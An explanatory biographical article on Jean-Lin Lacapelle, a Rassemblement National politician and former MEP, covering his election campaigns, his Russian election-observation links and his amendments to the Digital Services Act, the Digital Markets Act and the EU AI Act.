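# Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Rassemblement National politician and former Member of the European Parliament

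## Who is Jean-Lin Lacapelle, and what posts has he held in France?

Jean-Lin Lacapelle, born in Lyon on 17 April 1967, is a French politician of the Rassemblement National (RN), France's main far-right party. He was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from 1 February 2020 to 15 July 2024 and followed the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, for his political group. Readers outside France are most likely to come across his name because of that work. He has been active in the party for more than three decades, at first while employed elsewhere and from 2016 within the party's own organisation. He sat on two regional councils. He ran for the National Assembly in 2017 and 2024, losing by 664 votes the second time.

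### The party and the offices

Jean-Marie Le Pen founded the party in 1972 as the Front National (FN). As Vock (2022) pointed out in *Jordan Bardella is the rising star of the French far right*, a Le Pen led it for the next fifty years: first Jean-Marie, a convicted Holocaust denier, and from 2011 his daughter Marine. Lacapelle joined under Jean-Marie and rose under Marine, who gave the party its present name in 2018 and handed its presidency to Jordan Bardella in November 2022.

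Lacapelle has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP), which sits in Brussels and Strasbourg, but has never won election to the National Assembly in Paris. The two offices are easy to confuse in French because a member of the National Assembly is a *député* and an MEP is a *député européen*, often shortened in the press to *eurodéputé*.

Deputies and MEPs are also elected very differently. Each of the Assembly's 577 deputies represents one constituency, and most win it over two rounds of voting a week apart. If nobody wins outright in the first round, the top two candidates advance, along with anyone else whose votes equal at least 12.5 percent of the registered electorate. For France's seats in the European Parliament, each party puts up a single national list. Seats are allocated in proportion to the vote, and candidates take them in an order that the party chooses and voters cannot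 change. Lacapelle was 23rd on the RN's list in 2019, one place too low to win a seat at first. He entered the Parliament eight months later, when the United Kingdom left the EU and France received some of the seats that British members had vacated.

Lacapelle was shadow rapporteur on the AI Act for Identity and Democracy (ID), the European Parliament group to which the RN belonged from 2019 to 2024. Members of the Parliament sit by political group rather than by country, and each group brings together parties from at least a quarter of the EU's member states. Committees do most of the detailed work on legislation. When the European Commission proposes a law, the committee in charge appoints one of its members as rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position and leads the negotiations over it. The other groups may each appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the same text, tables amendments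 and negotiates for the group. Shadow rapporteurs cannot impose changes, so their influence depends on the votes they can bring and the willingness of other groups to deal.

### Regional councillor and L'Oréal manager

According to Fake Observers' *Jean-Lin Lacapelle*, a profile on a website about politically biased election observation, he has belonged to the party since the 1980s. He turned 22 in 1989, so he must have joined at that age or younger. The FN was then new to national politics, having won its first seats in the European Parliament in 1984 and a sizeable group of seats in the National Assembly in 1986.

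Fake Observers also lists him as a regional councillor for Centre-Val de Loire from 1998 to 2010 and for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, from 2015 to 2021. France held regional elections in 1998, 2004, 2010, 2015 and 2021, so he would have served two full terms in the first region and one in the second. Regional councils run upper secondary schools and regional trains, and fund much of the country's vocational training. An ordinary councillor debates and votes on these matters but does not administer them, and the work leaves room for a career outside politics.

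Lacapelle held a commercial post at L'Oréal, the French cosmetics company, until 2016. By then he had been a party member for at least 25 years and a regional councillor for more than twelve. He later spoke for the party in public. His career differs from those of colleagues who went straight from university into jobs as parliamentary assistants. Jordan Bardella, who is 28 years younger, became party president at 27.

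In 2024, Lacapelle stood for the National Assembly in Loiret, the department that includes Orléans, the capital of Centre-Val de Loire. His opponent called him an outsider, although he had sat on the regional council for twelve years before leaving it fourteen years earlier.

### On the party's staff

In 2016 Lacapelle left L'Oréal and spent March to September at IFOREL, the party's training institute. Such institutes teach local councillors how to read a budget, how council meetings work and what the law allows them to do. The FN particularly needed one because it had won control of about a dozen town halls in 2014 and hundreds of seats on regional and local councils, many of them filled by people who had never held office.

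He then became deputy secretary-general and held the post until 2018. In a French party, the secretary-general's office oversees the departmental federations, which recruit members and organise campaigns locally. The party also employed him as a national delegate until February 2020, when he took his seat as an MEP. These jobs involved organising rather than writing doctrine, and he held them during a difficult period for the party, which changed its name after Marine Le Pen lost the 2017 presidential election. It is hard to judge from job titles how much of the reorganisation was his own work.

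Lacapelle first ran for the National Assembly in June 2017, while still a councillor for Île-de-France. He was the FN candidate in the 12th constituency of Bouches-du-Rhône, near Marseille and far from either of his regions. French law does not require candidates to live in the constituency. The constituency looked promising because it includes Marignane and Vitrolles, two towns where the far right had won the town hall in the 1990s, and because the sitting Socialist deputy, Vincent Burroni, was not standing again. The local news site Gomet' listed fourteen candidates, including a second from the far right, Jacques Closterman.

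Lacapelle was eliminated in the first round, but sources disagree on his share of the vote. Gomet' reported 24.22 percent for Éric Diard of the conservative Les Républicains, 23.25 percent for the candidate of Emmanuel Macron's new party, and 12.5 percent for Lacapelle. A published table of results gives Lacapelle 21.86 percent, which is much more plausible. Gomet' described the fight for the run-off as extremely close, which makes little sense if the FN was more than ten points behind. The same article also contradicts itself elsewhere, announcing a run-off between Les Républicains and the left-wing La France insoumise while placing Macron's candidate second. The 12.5 figure may have come from the qualifying rule, which uses the same percentage.

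On the higher figure, he missed second place by about 1.4 points. He could not advance from third place either, because that required votes from 12.5 percent of registered voters. Fewer than half of France's voters turned out that day, and at that turnout a candidate needed roughly 26 percent of the votes cast to reach the threshold.

### Off the European list

The RN dropped Lacapelle from its list for the European election of June 2024. L'Express reported the change on 25 April 2024, in *Le changement de dernière minute au RN, les déboires de Reconquête*, and attributed it to his "recurrent excesses". This is the magazine's account of the party's reasons, and it mentions no particular act. Because France elects its MEPs from closed national lists, he could not be re-elected for the RN without a place on its list, even though the party came first by a wide margin on 9 June. His mandate ended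 five weeks later.

He kept some standing in the party. President Macron dissolved the National Assembly on the evening of the European vote, and parties had a week to find candidates for several hundred constituencies. The RN chose Lacapelle for the fifth constituency of Loiret. *Elezioni Francia 2024/ Lacapelle (RN)* (2024), a campaign interview in the Italian outlet Il Sussidiario, described him as the party's spokesman and the official in charge of its vote abroad. The second post concerns French citizens living abroad, who elect eleven deputies of their own and can vote in presidential elections at their consulates.

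Lacapelle told Il Sussidiario about the RN's wish to widen its alliances in the European Parliament and explained its pact with Éric Ciotti, the president of Les Républicains, who had just broken with most of his own party's leadership to make it. His speaking on these subjects suggests that the RN had some confidence in him, since it probably would not have let him do so if it had wanted him out of sight. The haste of the snap election may partly explain his return, but not why the RN chose him for a seat it had good reason to think it could win.

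### The fifth constituency of Loiret, 2024

The RN had lost this constituency by 11 votes in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Loiret's 5th constituency*. The winner, Anthony Brosse, was now defending the seat. He belonged to Macron's camp and had been a local councillor in the north of the department since 2014.

Run-offs there had not always been close. In one held before the RPR, a Gaullist party, dissolved itself in 2002, Jean-Paul Charié beat the FN's candidate by 72.12 percent to 27.88, with 31,305 votes to 12,103. Much of the old conservative majority had broken up by 2024, and both sides sought its voters. Lacapelle used the press to defend a pact with Les Républicains, while Brosse asked for the votes of "gaullistes".

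Lacapelle led the first round on 30 June with 20,893 votes, or 43.37 percent, and Brosse reached the run-off with a little over 10,000. In his second-round leaflet, *Toujours avec vous* (Brosse, 2024), Brosse appealed for the combined support of centrists, Gaullists and the Nouveau Front Populaire, the alliance of left-wing parties. He warned that abstaining or casting a blank vote would help the far right.

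Brosse also criticized his opponent's lack of local roots. Without naming Lacapelle, he called him *parachuté*, the French term for a candidate whom a party brings in from outside the constituency, and described him as having been a Parisian, then a man of Orléans, then someone who went as far as Bouches-du-Rhône. This was accurate about where Lacapelle had sought or held office, but it omitted that Orléans is in Loiret and that a dozen years on the regional council gave him some connection to the area.

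Brosse also attacked Lacapelle over Russia. In a campaign leaflet, he asked whether voters wanted a deputy who "soutient les ennemis de la France" (supports France's enemies), and named Russia as one of them. Two weeks before the run-off, Laurent, Leloup and Mas (2024) reported in the Le Monde article *Au RN, ces investitures qui contredisent la ligne officielle et la « normalisation »* that Lacapelle was among at least four RN candidates who had "observed" Russia's 2020 constitutional referendum. The vote allowed Vladimir Putin to seek two more terms, and they described it as marred by substantial fraud. They counted at least nine RN candidates who had acted as observers of elections in Russia or occupied parts of Ukraine between 2017 and 2021.

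Their article focused on the contrast with the party's official line. Marine Le Pen maintained that she had condemned the invasion of Ukraine as clearly as anyone could, and Bardella had spoken in 2023 of collective naivety about Putin's ambitions. The party did not answer Le Monde's requests for an explanation. Lacapelle's case was milder than some that Laurent and colleagues gathered, which included candidates with a record of antisemitic or racist statements. Observing a foreign vote is also different from endorsing a war that began two years later.

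Most of Brosse's leaflet argued against Bardella's national programme and did not concern Lacapelle. Brosse cited the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, to put the cost of retirement at 60 at no less than €26 billion a year, and listed the successive versions of the pledge that Bardella had given during June. He also said the RN had not explained how it would pay for a €17 billion cut in VAT on fuel and energy. Because the election might have made Bardella prime minister, local candidates in both camps were to some extent stand-ins for national figures.

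On 7 July Brosse beat Lacapelle by 23,999 votes to 23,335, or 50.70 percent to 49.30. Lacapelle had gained 2,442 votes in a week, and Brosse between 13,000 and 14,000.

Nearly all of that difference came from people whose first choice was no longer on the ballot. Lacapelle's first-round share implies a total of about 48,200 valid votes, of which about 17,000 went to candidates placed third or lower. His gain equals about one in seven of those votes. Because the ballot is secret and some people will have voted in only one round, it is impossible to know from these figures what any one candidate's supporters did, but there is little doubt about the general direction. The same thing happened across the country, where more than 200 left-wing and centrist candidates who had qualified for the run-off in third place withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against the RN.

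After winning 43 percent in the first round, Lacapelle needed only a modest share of the remaining voters. He would have become a deputy if 333 of Brosse's voters had chosen him instead. The allegations about Russia, the charge that he was an outsider, or a better-known RN candidate could each have shifted that many votes. Many other factors could have too, so there is good reason not to single out one cause.

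### Since the defeat

His European mandate ended eight days after the run-off, leaving him without a seat in any of the assemblies he had served in. He continued to speak for the RN. In *Lacapelle Exclusive for REUC*, an interview with a Serbian digital magazine, Dobrijević introduced him as a former MEP and a member of the delegation for relations with Serbia, and mentioned no party office. The interview is undated, but the questions concern the crisis around the government of Sébastien Lecornu, who became prime minister in September 2025.

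Lacapelle used "we" for the RN throughout and kept to the party's positions. He called for another dissolution of the Assembly and predicted that the government would fall within weeks. He told Dobrijević that national law should take precedence over EU law and that the EU's pact on migration and asylum should be scrapped. He accused the Union of threatening to refuse Serbia membership because it trades with Russia and does not recognise Kosovo. He wanted European countries to do more together only on large technical projects, giving space, digital technology and AI as examples. He also blamed successive governments for a "historic deficit" of €3,300 billion, but that figure is roughly the size of France's accumulated public debt. The deficit, which is the amount the state overspends in a single year, is far smaller.

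That interview is the latest public record of his political activity. No available record shows that he was a candidate in the March 2026 municipal elections or the September 2026 Senate elections, or that he currently holds a party post.

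## What did he do in the European Parliament?

Lacapelle sat in the European Parliament for four and a half years. He worked mainly on consumer and digital law at first, and later on foreign policy and defence too. He opposed giving the EU new powers, especially over health, defence and diplomacy. He also wanted the EU to treat foreign technology companies more harshly than the European Commission proposed, which would have required a strong EU.

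### The Brexit seat

France elected 79 MEPs in May 2019, but only 74 could take their seats while the United Kingdom remained in the EU. The RN won 22 of those 74 seats and one of the five that were delayed, which went to Lacapelle, 23rd on its list. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020, and his mandate began the next day. Of the 73 seats it gave up, 27 went to under-represented countries and 46 were kept in reserve for future EU members (European Parliament, 2020). Agence Europe's *After Brexit Renew Europe group will welcome most new MEPs* listed Lacapelle as one of three newcomers to the ID group, with an Italian and a Dutchman.

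Lacapelle welcomed Brexit, though several other new members spoke of it with regret. "Finally, the people are respected," he said in Gulf Times' *Goodbye hello as new MEPs join parliament*, a report by the news agency AFP. He added that the Parliament had done all it could to thwart Britain's departure, which was an exaggeration. The Parliament had no power to keep a country in the EU, and two days before Brexit it approved the withdrawal agreement by 621 votes to 49. Much of the delay came from the House of Commons, which had rejected an earlier deal three times.

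Lacapelle also worked on relations with Britain early in his time as an MEP. Parltrack's *Activities of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE related to 2020/2023(INI)* shows that he followed, on his group's behalf, a committee opinion on the coming trade talks. In April 2020 he proposed that the EU should treat Britain no less favourably than Britain treated the EU on the "level playing field", the rules that stop either side from undercutting the other.

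### Committees and delegations

In February 2020 Lacapelle became a full member of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection and a substitute member of the Committee on International Trade. Substitutes can attend and speak but vote only in place of an absent member. He joined the Committee on Foreign Affairs in March 2022 and its Subcommittee on Security and Defence that November.

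IMCO deals with the rules for selling goods and services across the EU, including product safety, customs and consumer rights. The EU bases most of its technology laws on its power to regulate the single market, so IMCO often takes the lead on them. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, on how online platforms handle illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, on the conduct of the largest platforms, which it called gatekeepers. It proposed the AI Act four months later. Lacapelle worked on all three more because he sat on IMCO than because of anything in his earlier career.

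He also belonged to the delegations for Serbia and for the joint assembly with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and was a substitute member of those for Iran and Russia. Delegations meet politicians from other countries and have no legislative power.

The topics of his speeches changed with his committee work. Until early 2022 he spoke often about the pandemic and digital policy. After he joined the Committee on Foreign Affairs, he took part in at least nine debates on the Western Balkans and in others on Armenia, China and defence.

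### Counting his work

*Activities of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE*, a page on Parltrack, which compiles the Parliament's records, lists 90 plenary speeches and 311 written explanations of vote. These explanations are short texts in which an MEP gives reasons for a vote, and they have no effect on the result. Parltrack also counts about 2,300 amendments and 72 written questions. The speech count is slightly too high because it includes one debate on Armenia four times.

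The amendment count is a good record of what Lacapelle was willing to support in public, but a poor guide to how much he wrote. Any number of MEPs can sign the same amendment, and Parltrack counts it once for each of them. Lacapelle signed 1,525 of his amendments, about two-thirds, with Virginie Joron, an RN colleague on IMCO. Assistants and group staff also draft many amendments.

He was a shadow rapporteur on three reports, which covered the AI Act, an agreement with Chile and preparing the EU for enlargement. He had the same role on seven IMCO opinions, in which the committee advises another committee in charge of a text. Their subjects included competition policy, health emergencies, product design and online child sexual abuse. These ten assignments mattered more than the raw totals because they gave him a place in negotiations with other groups.

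### The Digital Services Act

Lacapelle took positions on the Digital Services Act months before the Commission proposed it. In May 2020 he proposed that IMCO call for a ban on shadow banning (quietly hiding a user's posts from others) except where the user had clearly done something wrong. Parltrack's *Activities of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE related to 2020/2022(INI)* also includes his warning that some automated moderation tools cannot consider context and may restrict lawful speech. In the same amendments he complained that state aid to established newspapers was unfair to digital news outlets that received none.

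He then signed 34 amendments to a report in which the Parliament told the Commission what it wanted from the new law. The most consequential, listed in Parltrack's *34 Amendments of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE related to 2020/2018(INL)*, called for a directive. A directive sets goals that each EU country writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly and in the same words everywhere. Lacapelle argued that a directive would let countries keep their own approaches to commercial law and freedom of expression. The Commission chose a regulation. The usual argument for one is that a platform operating in 27 countries should not face 27 versions of the same rule.

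Other amendments in that set would have given users more protection against wrongful removals. They would have required both the person reporting a post and the platform announcing its decision to identify the exact content at issue. Platforms would also have had to tell users about out-of-court settlement and their right to go to a national court. He also wanted businesses to have a named person responsible, so that fraudsters could not escape by dissolving a company.

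After the Commission published its proposal, Lacapelle signed 274 amendments to it. Parltrack's *273 Amendments of Virginie JORON related to 2020/0361(COD)* contains the same early amendments, with the same numbers and wording. Seven of the first 22 on Joron's list correct only non-English versions of the text. Two more both count toward Lacapelle's total, although one deletes a passage that the other keeps in edited form. Lacapelle and Joron may have wanted a fallback, or different people may have drafted the two amendments.

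The early amendments concern recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose. Recitals create no obligations themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. Some of the changes would have mattered:

| Amendment | Commission's proposal | Change that Lacapelle and Joron sought |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | Describes the spread of "unlawful or otherwise harmful" information | Refers only to illegal content |
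| 223 | Defines illegal content broadly, with examples such as hate speech and counterfeit goods | Defines it strictly, by the law of the member state concerned |
| 280 | Expects a host that learns of illegal content to remove it "expeditiously" | Drops the word and ties removal to illegality under EU or national law |
| 290 | Has no such paragraph | Asks marketplaces to check that traders from outside the EU meet safety rules before admitting them |

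The first three changes all respond to a concern about free speech. If a law covers content that is merely harmful, or demands very fast decisions, a platform has good reason to delete anything doubtful, because leaving up an illegal post may harm it more than removing a lawful one. But the proposed definition relied on the law of "the Member State concerned" without settling which state that was when someone in one country posted for readers in another. Slower removal would also have helped people who post threats or private images.

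The fourth change would have removed a marketplace's protection from liability if a foreign trader had no representative in the EU who could answer for a dangerous product. Lacapelle was thus much more willing to make platforms police goods than speech.

He had little success with the law as a whole. IMCO adopted its version in December 2021 by 36 votes to 7, with two abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose’s draft report on DSA proposal*. It later approved the final deal with national governments by 36 to 5, with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Internal Market Committee endorses agreement on Digital Services Act*. These majorities were so large that the other groups did not need ID's votes. The law kept the broad definition of illegal content and the duty to act expeditiously. It does require marketplaces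 to collect traders' details before admitting them, but this is a milder obligation than the one in amendment 290.

### Technology companies, data and weapons

Lacapelle wanted much harsher penalties in the Digital Markets Act than the Commission had proposed. Parltrack lists several new articles for the law under his name. One would have suspended a gatekeeper's service in the EU if the gatekeeper failed to pay a fine. Others would have allowed the EU to fine company directors up to 15 percent of their previous year's income, or ban them from entering a member state, for systematic and deliberate violations. The final law has heavy fines for companies but no such penalties for individuals.

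He also signed an amendment aimed at gatekeepers that earned a lot in Europe but employed few people there. It would have required the Commission to impose remedies within two years whenever a company's European workforce was "less than 30% of the European share of worldwide turnover". This formula seems unworkable because it compares a number of employees with a share of revenue.

These amendments would have made the Commission much more powerful, but they would also have let national governments direct it. A new group of national regulators, chaired by a member state's representative, would have set the Commission's investigation priorities each year. The adopted law created a high-level group that only gives advice.

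Lacapelle took a similar position on data. He suggested taxing digital companies by the volume of data they collect, and wanted to ban storing or analysing health data and other intimate information outside the EU. He also objected to the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In an opinion on competition policy, he called for "the full and uniform application of European law" to data, which is difficult to reconcile with his later view that national law should take precedence.

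His work on a fund to help EU countries buy weapons together shows the same tension. Parltrack's *Activities of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE related to 2022/0219(COD)* lists 24 amendments, all from February 2023. On 1 February he proposed that at least half of the purchases should come from production in Europe. On 13 February, in other committees, he demanded that all the orders go to EU companies. He also wanted to exclude Turkey, prevent any merging of national arms industries, and lower the minimum number of countries buying together from the Commission's three to two. The final law kept the minimum at three. In an amendment to a later defence report, he described the fund as a "Trojan horse" that would let the Commission take over defence powers.

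### A Europe of nations

Lacapelle told Il Sussidiario in 2024 that the RN had never been anti-European and opposed only the EU's current model. He wanted a "great Europe of nations" that would not dissolve the countries in it. He ruled out a deal with the centre-right European People's Party, which he blamed for Europe's migration policy and falling purchasing power. He hoped to unite nationalist parties, including Giorgia Meloni's Fratelli d'Italia.

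His votes from 2020 show that he was comfortable with European bodies that had a narrow job and left governments in charge. He supported emergency Covid money for businesses and health care, though he complained that it was small and slow to arrive compared with what national governments were spending. He voted against a resolution on Europe's joint response to the pandemic because he opposed its call for more EU power over health. When he approved the accounts of the Euratom Supply Agency, which helps countries secure nuclear fuel, he praised the agency as proof that Europe could succeed without federalism or technocracy.

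By the time of his interview with Dobrijević, he had broadened this into an argument that the EU grows through crises, using Covid to take over health policy, the energy crisis to take over energy and the war in Ukraine to take over defence. The EU did take on new tasks in each crisis, such as buying vaccines jointly, but national governments agreed to these measures and still run their own hospitals and armies.

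His answer was to put national law above EU law, which would change the Union more than anything else he proposed. Since 1964 the EU's Court of Justice has held that European law prevails when the two conflict. Without that rule, a government could agree to a common regulation and then pass a national law to escape it. Supporters of his position reply that voters can remove a national government but have far less control over decisions made in Brussels. Lacapelle told Dobrijević that an RN government would change the EU from within, but did not explain how it would persuade the other member states to give up the rule.

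He was most consistent on migration. In 2020 he voted to let Frontex, the EU's border agency, operate in Montenegro and Serbia, noting that those countries would have to approve each operation. But he refused to approve the agency's accounts, complaining that it picked up people at sea when it should have been stopping them. He later signed an amendment describing sea rescues by charities as effectively "human smuggling", and another making EU aid to poorer countries conditional on their controlling migration and taking people back. He also called for the repeal of the Pact on Migration and Asylum, a set of 2024 laws on border checks and sharing responsibility for asylum seekers. He wanted to rewrite the Schengen rules on travel without border checks and return control of borders to national governments.

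### Enlargement and Serbia

As an MEP, Lacapelle opposed admitting Serbia to the EU, though he later accused the EU of threatening to keep it out. In amendments to the enlargement report for which he was shadow rapporteur, he argued that admitting the Western Balkan countries was against existing members' interests. He compared enlargement to a "Ponzi scheme", in which each new entrant covers up problems that the EU has not solved. He also described Ukraine and Moldova as threats to the EU's stability.

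He proposed that candidate countries should keep control of their own foreign policy, and that the EU should judge them on democracy, law and economic strength before asking whether they agreed with it about Russia. Someone can believe this and still want the EU to admit no new members, so his positions can be consistent. Still, it is strange that he condemned threatening candidates with the loss of their chance at membership, since he also wanted them kept out, for different reasons.

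### Election observation and Russia

Lacapelle, Hélène Laporte, Julie Lechanteux and Virginie Joron, all RN MEPs at the time, observed Russia's 2020 constitutional vote, according to Laurent and colleagues. Joron also worked with Lacapelle on many amendments. Politicians who make such visits on their own do not represent the Parliament, which chooses its official observers separately, but their titles can make a vote look more credible. It is unclear who invited Lacapelle or what he said during the visit.

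Fake Observers also links him to Russia's September 2021 parliamentary election, which it says experts called the dirtiest in the country's history. Laurent and colleagues name a different RN candidate, Frédéric Boccaletti, as an observer that year and mention Lacapelle only in connection with 2020, so the evidence for a second visit is much weaker.

In June 2024 Lacapelle told Il Sussidiario that the RN, like many others, had been close to Putin until the invasion of Ukraine, and that its leaders had condemned the aggression ever since. Both votes on Russia came before the invasion began in February 2022, so they do not contradict him.

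His amendments from 2023 are harder to judge. He argued that letting Ukraine join NATO would make tension with Russia permanent and might bring another Cold War, and he opposed a call for EU countries in NATO to spend at least 2 percent of national income on defence. He could have held both positions without sympathy for Putin, and some NATO governments were also reluctant to admit Ukraine. He also kept the words "Russia's war of aggression" in his own text on enlargement. But he proposed deleting a whole paragraph from a recommendation on relations with India. It urged India to join in condemning the war and urged European companies to stop buying fuel made from Russian oil. If he had objected only to the pressure over oil, he could have kept the appeal to condemn the invasion.

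## What part did he play in the EU AI Act?

As a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, Lacapelle signed 183 amendments to it, by Parltrack's count. He and the MEPs who worked with him wanted to keep more data in Europe, stop high-risk systems from making decisions without human approval and let EU countries adopt stricter rules of their own. There is little sign that he changed the law. A few of these ideas resemble parts of the final text, but no evidence links those parts to him.

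### What the Act does

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. It bans a few practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm, most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in unrelated situations. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or running a power grid, remain legal, but developers must control the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, must document them and publish a summary of the material used to train them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

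Most of the rules on general-purpose models were added after Lacapelle's amendments. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and he and his colleagues tabled their changes in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft then mostly covered cameras, hiring tools and credit scores.

### A shared file

IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly led Parliament's work on the Act. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE. Parltrack's *3 Shadow reports of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE* lists him on the joint report without assigning him to either committee. He sat on IMCO but not on LIBE, so he probably covered the consumer and market side. It is unclear whether an ID colleague did the same job in LIBE.

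In the Committee on Legal Affairs, three other ID members, Gilles Lebreton, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gunnar Beck, signed an amendment that would have let countries restrict AI systems that threatened their sovereignty. The amendment appears in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022).

Parltrack credits Lacapelle with 36 earlier amendments to other Parliament reports on AI: 12 on ethics, 11 on AI for consumers, six on education and culture, four on liability and three on criminal law. Parliament could use those reports to ask the Commission for legislation, but they could not bind companies or governments.

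The Act drew far more amendments than those reports. IMCO and LIBE debated some 3,000 of them on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Lacapelle's 183 amendments were about 6 percent of that total, while ID held about 9 percent of the Parliament's seats.

### A minimum standard for 27 countries

The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), prepared for the committees' vote, lists Lacapelle first among the signatories of amendments 785 and 877. Virginie Joron, Hélène Laporte and Markus Buchheit, a German from the far-right AfD, also signed both, and Garraud signed 785. Parltrack's *182 Amendments of Hélène LAPORTE related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)* give the wording of many related amendments but not the names of the other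 signatories. Lacapelle probably signed the amendments below, since these MEPs worked as a team and his total is only one higher than Laporte's. The changes to recitals discussed here came without written reasons, so their purpose can only be inferred.

The most far-reaching amendments would have made the Act a minimum standard. The Commission wanted one set of rules, with countries able to add restrictions only where the Act allowed it. Amendments 323 and 410 would have inserted the word "minimum" into the recitals on the level of protection and on standards for high-risk systems. Amendment 317 would have added that the Act did not affect "stricter national legislation governing the protection of fundamental rights". With these changes, France could have banned a use of AI that Germany allowed.

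This would have suited governments that wanted to go further than the EU, but companies would have lost the main benefit of a common law. A small firm selling a hiring tool in ten countries might have had to meet ten sets of rules. Andreas Schwab, a German from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), made this kind of objection in plenary on 13 June 2023, when he called for uniform rules and warned against a race between 27 countries (European Parliament, *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)*, verbatim record, 2023). The final Act mostly follows his approach, but it allows stricter national laws in a few areas, including facial recognition and workers' rights.

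By contrast, Amendment 526 would have made harm to a country's public order or national security a reason for the EU to classify a system as high-risk. This is odd, because the RN normally wants national governments to handle national security alone.

### Facial recognition

Police use of live facial recognition was the most divisive subject in the 2023 debate. The Commission had proposed to ban it in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to find victims such as missing children, to stop a terrorist attack or another threat to life, and to catch people suspected of serious crimes. The suspected crime had to be on an EU list of 32 offences and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

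Where the Commission had written that live identification may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance", amendment 455 stated that it constitutes constant surveillance. Even so, amendment 471 kept all three exceptions. It dropped the EU list, raised the sentence threshold from three years to ten and left each country to decide which crimes deserved such a sentence. That would have ruled out many lesser offences at first, but a government could have widened police powers by raising the maximum penalty for a crime. Garraud, a former judge who signed many of the other amendments, did not sign this one.

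By June 2023 IMCO and LIBE supported a full ban on live use. The EPP wanted exceptions, and Geoffroy Didier of Les Républicains defended the three-year threshold. Alessandro Panza, an Italian in Lacapelle's group, urged colleagues not to be afraid of using AI to prevent terrorism. The Parliament kept the full ban in its position but gave it up in talks with national governments. The final Act has three exceptions, an EU list of crimes and a threshold of four years, and is much closer to the Commission's version than to amendment 471.

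### Foreign police and European data

In Amendment 877, the RN joined the left in proposing to delete an exemption for foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under police or judicial agreements with the EU or its member states. Social democrats, Greens, the Left and two liberals tabled identical deletions. Some may have feared for suspects' rights, while others may have objected to giving foreign police an exemption that European police did not have. The final Act keeps the exemption but requires adequate safeguards for people's rights. Lacapelle should not be credited with that condition, since the social democrats alone had more than twice as many seats as his group, ID.

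Amendment 632 would have required European organisations to develop and run the shared data collections that the EU is building to help developers train AI, for example in health. It would also have barred any of the data from leaving the EU's territory or legal jurisdiction. Lacapelle had already asked for similar limits on health data. Such a rule would protect patients from foreign laws like the US Cloud Act, but it could stop a French hospital from sharing data with British or American researchers.

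### Stricter duties for developers

Amendment 642 would have stopped high-risk systems from making decisions without a human operator's approval. This makes sense for a visa application or a job offer, but it would be unworkable for a system that must cut power to part of an electricity grid within a fraction of a second, unless the phrase "where appropriate" in the Commission's text left room for exceptions. The final Act requires developers to let people override or stop a high-risk system. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, and even there it allows some exceptions.

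Other amendments would also have made the Act tougher on developers:

- Amendment 426 removed a passage that tied the ban on manipulation to an intention to distort someone's behaviour. Intentions are hard to prove.
- Amendment 664 called for high-risk systems whose design would, as far as possible, prevent customers from using them for anything except their intended purpose.
- Amendment 361 concerned the list of programming techniques in the Commission's definition of AI. The Commission could have added techniques to the list but never removed any. The final Act has no such list.

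None of these three changes made an exception for small firms, which would have found them hardest to meet.

The wording on discrimination is more mixed. The Commission had warned that hiring systems may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", and amendment 562 replaced this with a plainer warning that they may lead to discrimination. The Commission had also written that systems that decide whether to refuse or cut welfare benefits "may" infringe people's fundamental rights, and amendment 575 stated that they will.

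More surprisingly, amendment 673 would have strengthened the Commission by giving more weight to technical specifications that the Commission itself adopts. Companies can usually show that a product complies with EU law by following standards from European standardisation bodies, where industry has strong influence. As with the Digital Markets Act, being strict with companies meant giving Brussels more power. The final Act treats the Commission's specifications as a fallback for when suitable standards are missing.

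### From the committees to the final vote

Most of these amendments probably never came to a separate vote. Negotiators wrote compromise texts for groups of articles, and adopting a compromise cancelled every individual amendment to the same passages. According to the voting list, compromise 6 would cancel amendments 317, 323, 410, 785 and 877, and compromise 12 would cancel amendment 361. The committees approved their report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. It contained 771 amendments, according to Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee*.

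Negotiators may have put part of a cancelled amendment into the compromise, so cancellation does not always mean that an amendment failed. They had plenty of time to do so. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* mentions "long months of internal negotiations", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, spoke of hundreds of hours of negotiation. It is unclear how many of those hours Lacapelle attended or what he asked for.

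He did not speak in the plenary debate of 13 June or add a written statement to it. Several other groups chose speakers who had negotiated the text, including van Sparrentak and the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski. ID chose Anders Vistisen, a Dane. Vistisen was open to regulation and said deepfakes and the protection of children were real concerns, but he warned that earlier laws on technology companies had encouraged censorship. Philippe Olivier of the RN also supported regulation, but thought it was not enough for a continent that had missed every technological turning point in 30 years. Panza praised the Commission, which he said he had never spared from criticism, and asked it not to overload small firms with paperwork. None of the three opposed the Act.

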